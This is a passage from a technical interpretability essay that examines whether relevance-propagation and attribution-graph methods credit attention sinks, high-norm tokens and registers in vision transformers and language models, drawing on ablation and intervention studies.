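| Competition for attention | Partly at the key, hardly at the token: the derivative misses much of a strong sink's effect, and LayerNorm cancels the rest | No: the attention weights are constants | Partly: relevance reaches the key, but it can be far too small. None if the code skips the softmax |
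| Length | Hardly: the derivative includes the scale, but it is almost flat at such a length | Partly: later updates correctly get little relevance, but nothing credits the length for that | Partly, for the same reason as CP-LRP |
| Creation by neurons and biases | Hardly: the neurons write almost parallel to the token, and the gradient is almost perpendicular to it | Partly: they share the relevance that reaches the token through its value | Partly: they also share what reaches it through its key |

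In the earlier example, a later layer adds a fixed vector to a four-channel token. The constant-scale rule gives the addition a score of −0.41 at the token's ordinary length and −0.0045 at a hundred times that length. Each score correctly describes how much the addition contributes to the normalized output, but the rule gives no unit relevance for shrinking that contribution.

The rules can find neurons whose influence comes from writing content that later layers use. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic", Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron linked to cold. After they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one linked to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. A register neuron is harder to find this way if it mainly gives a patch a key that attracts attention.

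OpenCLIP may be such a case, since its high-norm tokens leave only faint traces in the values. Suppose that a sink $s$ has a value of exactly zero, apart from the value bias, which reaches the output whatever the attention weights are. The rest of the head's output is then

$$o_i = (1 - A_{is})\,\bar o_i ,$$

where $\bar o_i$ is what the head would deliver if the sink were absent and the other weights grew in proportion. The sink works like a volume control. With a weight of 0.8, it reduces the head's output to a fifth. CP-LRP divides that fifth among the other tokens and gives the sink nothing. The neurons that created the sink then get nothing from this head either, although suppressing them would change its output fivefold.

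### From the token back to the pixels

A dark background in a pixel heatmap may mean that the high-norm token received relevance in a middle layer and passed it on to other patches, or that it never received any. The rule can have hidden the token at that layer only in the second case.

Suppose a background token holds 4 units of relevance just after the MLP that gave it its high norm. Going backwards, the relevance moves in three stages:

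1. At the MLP, most of it goes to the neurons that wrote the large channels, and from there to the entries of the same token that activated them. Biases absorb a share.
2. At the earlier attention layers, whatever the token gathered from other patches goes back to those patches through their values. AttnLRP also sends some to their keys and to the token's own query. The remainder stays at the token's position and follows the residual stream.
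3. At the input, biases, position embeddings and the starting vectors of the class token and any registers keep shares that a pixel heatmap cannot display.

With made-up numbers, the 4 units might end up as follows:

| Destination | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Pixels of the dog | 1.5 |
| Biases throughout the network | 1.1 |
| Position embeddings | 0.5 |
| Pixels of other background patches | 0.4 |
| Starting vectors of the class token and registers | 0.3 |
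| Pixels of the high-norm patch itself | 0.2 |

The heatmap shows only 0.2 at the background patch. It sums relevance over all routes from a pixel to the logit, so it looks the same whether the dog's relevance came directly from the dog's own tokens or through the sky token.

A patch may also become high-norm because it lacks distinctive content. If a register neuron fires by default and only distinctive content suppresses it, the neuron's bias absorbs most of the relevance. The patch's pixels then get little, even though painting a bird there could stop the neuron from firing and move the sink to another patch.

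Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, use AttnLRP to trace the vector of a single token in a vision transformer back to the pixels that drive it, wherever in the image they lie. Because they start from this vector instead of the class logit, their maps show where the token's content came from, but not how much the token mattered to the class. They summarize the attributions by taking the length of each token's vector of channel scores, which discards the sign and no longer conserves the total.

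They also show how missing a token's effects could distort further research. To avoid collecting too many uninformative tokens, such as sky and grass, they sample one token per image with a probability proportional to its contribution to the logits. This gives them 50,000 tokens per layer, from which they derive the concepts the network uses. If the contribution score understates the effects of sinks, the sample will contain few of them, and the resulting concepts will reveal little about what sinks do.

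### The argument that the rules hide a causal role

The case against the rules has five premises, and the evidence for them varies:

1. The output depends on having a high-norm token. This is well supported for the OpenCLIP and CLIP models that researchers have tested, at least for accuracy over whole test sets. For the outliers on DINOv2's own patches, there is no comparable result.
2. A substantial part of this dependence runs through the token's key. The faint traces in OpenCLIP's values suggest this, but nobody has restored the key without the value to check.
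3. The rules give the key too little relevance. For CP-LRP this is true by definition. For AttnLRP it holds in the constructed examples, and its size in trained vision transformers is unknown.
4. Relevance through the value does not make up the difference. This could fail, since a small value with a large weight can collect relevance from many queries and heads. In one language-model example, CP-LRP gave the start token, the usual sink, a strong score.
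5. People read a low score as evidence that the token did not matter. A heatmap invites this reading, though a careful user could avoid it.

If all five premises hold, the rules hide the token and mislead the reader. The second and fourth premises are the weakest, and measurements on a single trained model could show whether they hold.

One reply is that the rules measure only which content the network used, given where it attended and how it scaled each token. A sink with no content should then score zero. *DAVE* defends its own method on similar grounds.

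This is a reasonable defence of CP-LRP if the heatmap is labelled that way. But it fits poorly with the perturbation tests cited in support of the rules, because those tests erase patches and let the network recompute its attention. Accepting the tests as evidence of faithfulness means accepting interventions that change where the network attends. The defence works less well for AttnLRP, because Achtibat and colleagues criticized CP-LRP for leaving queries and keys unexplained.

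Another reply is that removing a sink puts the network in a state it never otherwise enters, so the damage exaggerates the sink's role. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. In models trained with registers, they overwrote all the registers after every block and trained linear classifiers on frozen features. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the Small models.

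| What replaces the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged network) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zero vectors | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their average over images | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Segmentation and patch matching showed the same pattern, as did the Base models. In DINOv2, the replacements noticeably changed the patch tokens, whose average cosine similarity with the originals was about 0.95. Replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the method does detect a token whose content matters. Parodi and colleagues conclude that these tasks depend on having plausible registers, but not on their exact content.

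This supports a low score for the image-specific content of a register, and perhaps of a high-norm patch, but not for the token's presence. Zero vectors are not harmful everywhere, since the Small models lost at most 1 point when four random patch tokens were zeroed. Registers are more sensitive to zeroing, perhaps because they receive 18% of the class token's attention in the last layer of DINOv2 and 29% in DINOv3.

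A register set to zero still competes for attention. LayerNorm turns the zero vector into its learned bias $\beta$, from which each attention layer computes the same key and value for every image, and the network was not trained with that key. Masking the register in attention would remove it, but the other patches would then receive more attention than they normally do. Because the network always has a sink, removing it by any method puts the network in a state it did not encounter in training.

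Later normalization cancels the sink's effect only if the head's output makes up nearly all of the token. Removing a sink with weight 0.8 and value zero multiplies the head's output by five. LayerNorm ignores the length of the whole token, but the token also contains everything else in the residual stream, so the head's share of it can still change. Suppose the class token's vector has length 10 and the head, with the sink present, adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, the head's part has length 0.10 with the sink and 0.45 without it. If the head instead adds a vector of length 100, its part goes from 0.995 to 0.9998.

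A trained network probably has both kinds of heads, and later layers that could compensate. In OpenCLIP, the loss of almost 16 points shows that normalization leaves much of the total effect intact. The effect may be much smaller for a single sink among six.

### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

The same choice arises in research on language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for drawing attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its next word. The nodes are mainly features, internal units that often have a recognizable meaning, and the edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. To make these contributions add up, the method freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators, as CP-LRP does. Each edge is a feature's activation times a derivative computed with these parts held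 constant. The main difference from CP-LRP is that the method replaces the MLPs with a separately trained network.

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention as a way to split the problem into two steps, first explaining what the model does given its attention patterns and then explaining the patterns. They acknowledge that the first step leaves some effects out. For example, when a model abbreviating "The National Digital Analytics Group" has already written the N, it continues with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly through attention patterns.

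In other examples, the graph leaves out the most important part of the explanation. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question, it traces the answer "B" to the B in the list of options, but not to whatever made B the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

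The earlier "Sally" appears in the graph because its value supplies the answer. But a sink with a value near zero would have almost no outgoing edges through attention, so a reader would see no sign in the graph that anything was missing.

The follow-up paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains the attention logits. If each token is a sum of features, an attention logit is a sum of terms for pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for what the features don't capture. For "Sally", the important heads combined a general search for names with one for names of aunts and uncles.

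This helps with only part of what a sink does. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the competition between positions, which determines the attention weights. It provides terms for every position, but a person has to search them to find out why the head did not attend somewhere. The expansion could still reveal something about sinks. For example, a large term between the query bias and a sink's key would mean that the sink attracts attention from every token, regardless of content. AttnLRP would give half of that term's relevance to the query side, where the bias would absorb it.

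One way to include competition is to explain a token's attention logit minus the average of the others. Adding a constant to every logit changes AttnLRP's scores but not this difference. In the constructed example with a sink of weight 0.8, the difference is always 2.08. It doesn't measure the effect on the output, which also depends on the values. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for tracing why heads attend where they do, so research in this area is active, but mostly for text.

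Kamath and colleagues also ran an intervention that would suit image sinks. In selected heads, they scaled down the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally" only where it entered the attention logits, leaving the values unchanged. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to a token. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Such compensation could make the measured effect of a sink in one head or layer small, even if the network depends on sinks overall.

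### Relevance with and without registers

Adding registers is a natural way to test whether a rule credits high-norm patches for their effects. If it does, the relevance of those patches should move from background positions to the registers. No published study appears to compute LRP scores for comparable models with and without registers. Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. compared such models using attention maps, norms and probes.

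Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, come closer, using a method without backward propagation. They apply a model's classifier to each patch token as if it were the class token, and count how often the object's patches score higher on average for the correct class than the background patches do. In the giant DINOv2, this happens in 75.6% of images without registers and 96.8% with them. In the Large model, registers lower the figure from 63.5% to 41.1%. In CLIP and OpenCLIP models, the background usually scores higher, and in one OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 the object's patches score higher in only 2.2% of images.

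The background also scores higher in a few ordinary classifiers, including two small versions of DeiT. Schaffer and colleagues report that this inversion does not come from unusual norms and is unrelated to registers. Class information in background tokens is therefore normal in some models, so a middle-layer relevance map that highlights the background is not necessarily wrong. However, the scores only measure what a token resembles, so they cannot establish whether later layers use it.

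Some studies apply LRP-like rules to the relevant model families without isolating high-norm patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses LibraGrad's corrected gradients to select sparse features in a standard vision transformer, DINOv2, and CLIP. It then measures how much of the class score remains when all other features are set to their medians. The correction raised the preserved share from 64.1% to 85.1% in DINOv2 and from 52.2% to 82.3% in CLIP. However, the study averages each feature over all tokens, so a few unusual patches can't stand out. Setting a feature to its median may also leave a typical sink largely in place. The gain is therefore good evidence for the corrected gradients in general, but little evidence of how they handle sinks.

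Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, apply AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP to process the image. They propagate relevance through the language model to the image tokens but not through CLIP, so a high score on a background token could reflect information that CLIP gathered from the object. They found that relevance often spread over the image instead of concentrating on the part the question was about, especially when the model answered wrongly. High-norm tokens may contribute to this, since Jiang and colleagues found that such tokens attract the language model's attention in a related LLaVA model.

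Jiang and colleagues' method of moving high norms to an added token would allow a cleaner comparison than using separately trained networks, because the weights and image stay the same. One could compute relevance at every layer before and after the move. If the added token receives the relevance that the background patches held, the rule credits the sink. If neither the token nor the patches hold much relevance, but masking the token from a middle layer onward changes the logit substantially, the rule misses the sink's effect.

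The added token starts as a vector of zeros, so it can't keep any relevance at the input, and any relevance it holds in the middle layers must go to other tokens or to biases. The code would need to specify in advance whether the backward pass follows the copied neuron activations to the original patch or treats them as constants. Following them returns the relevance to the background patch, as if the activations had never been moved.
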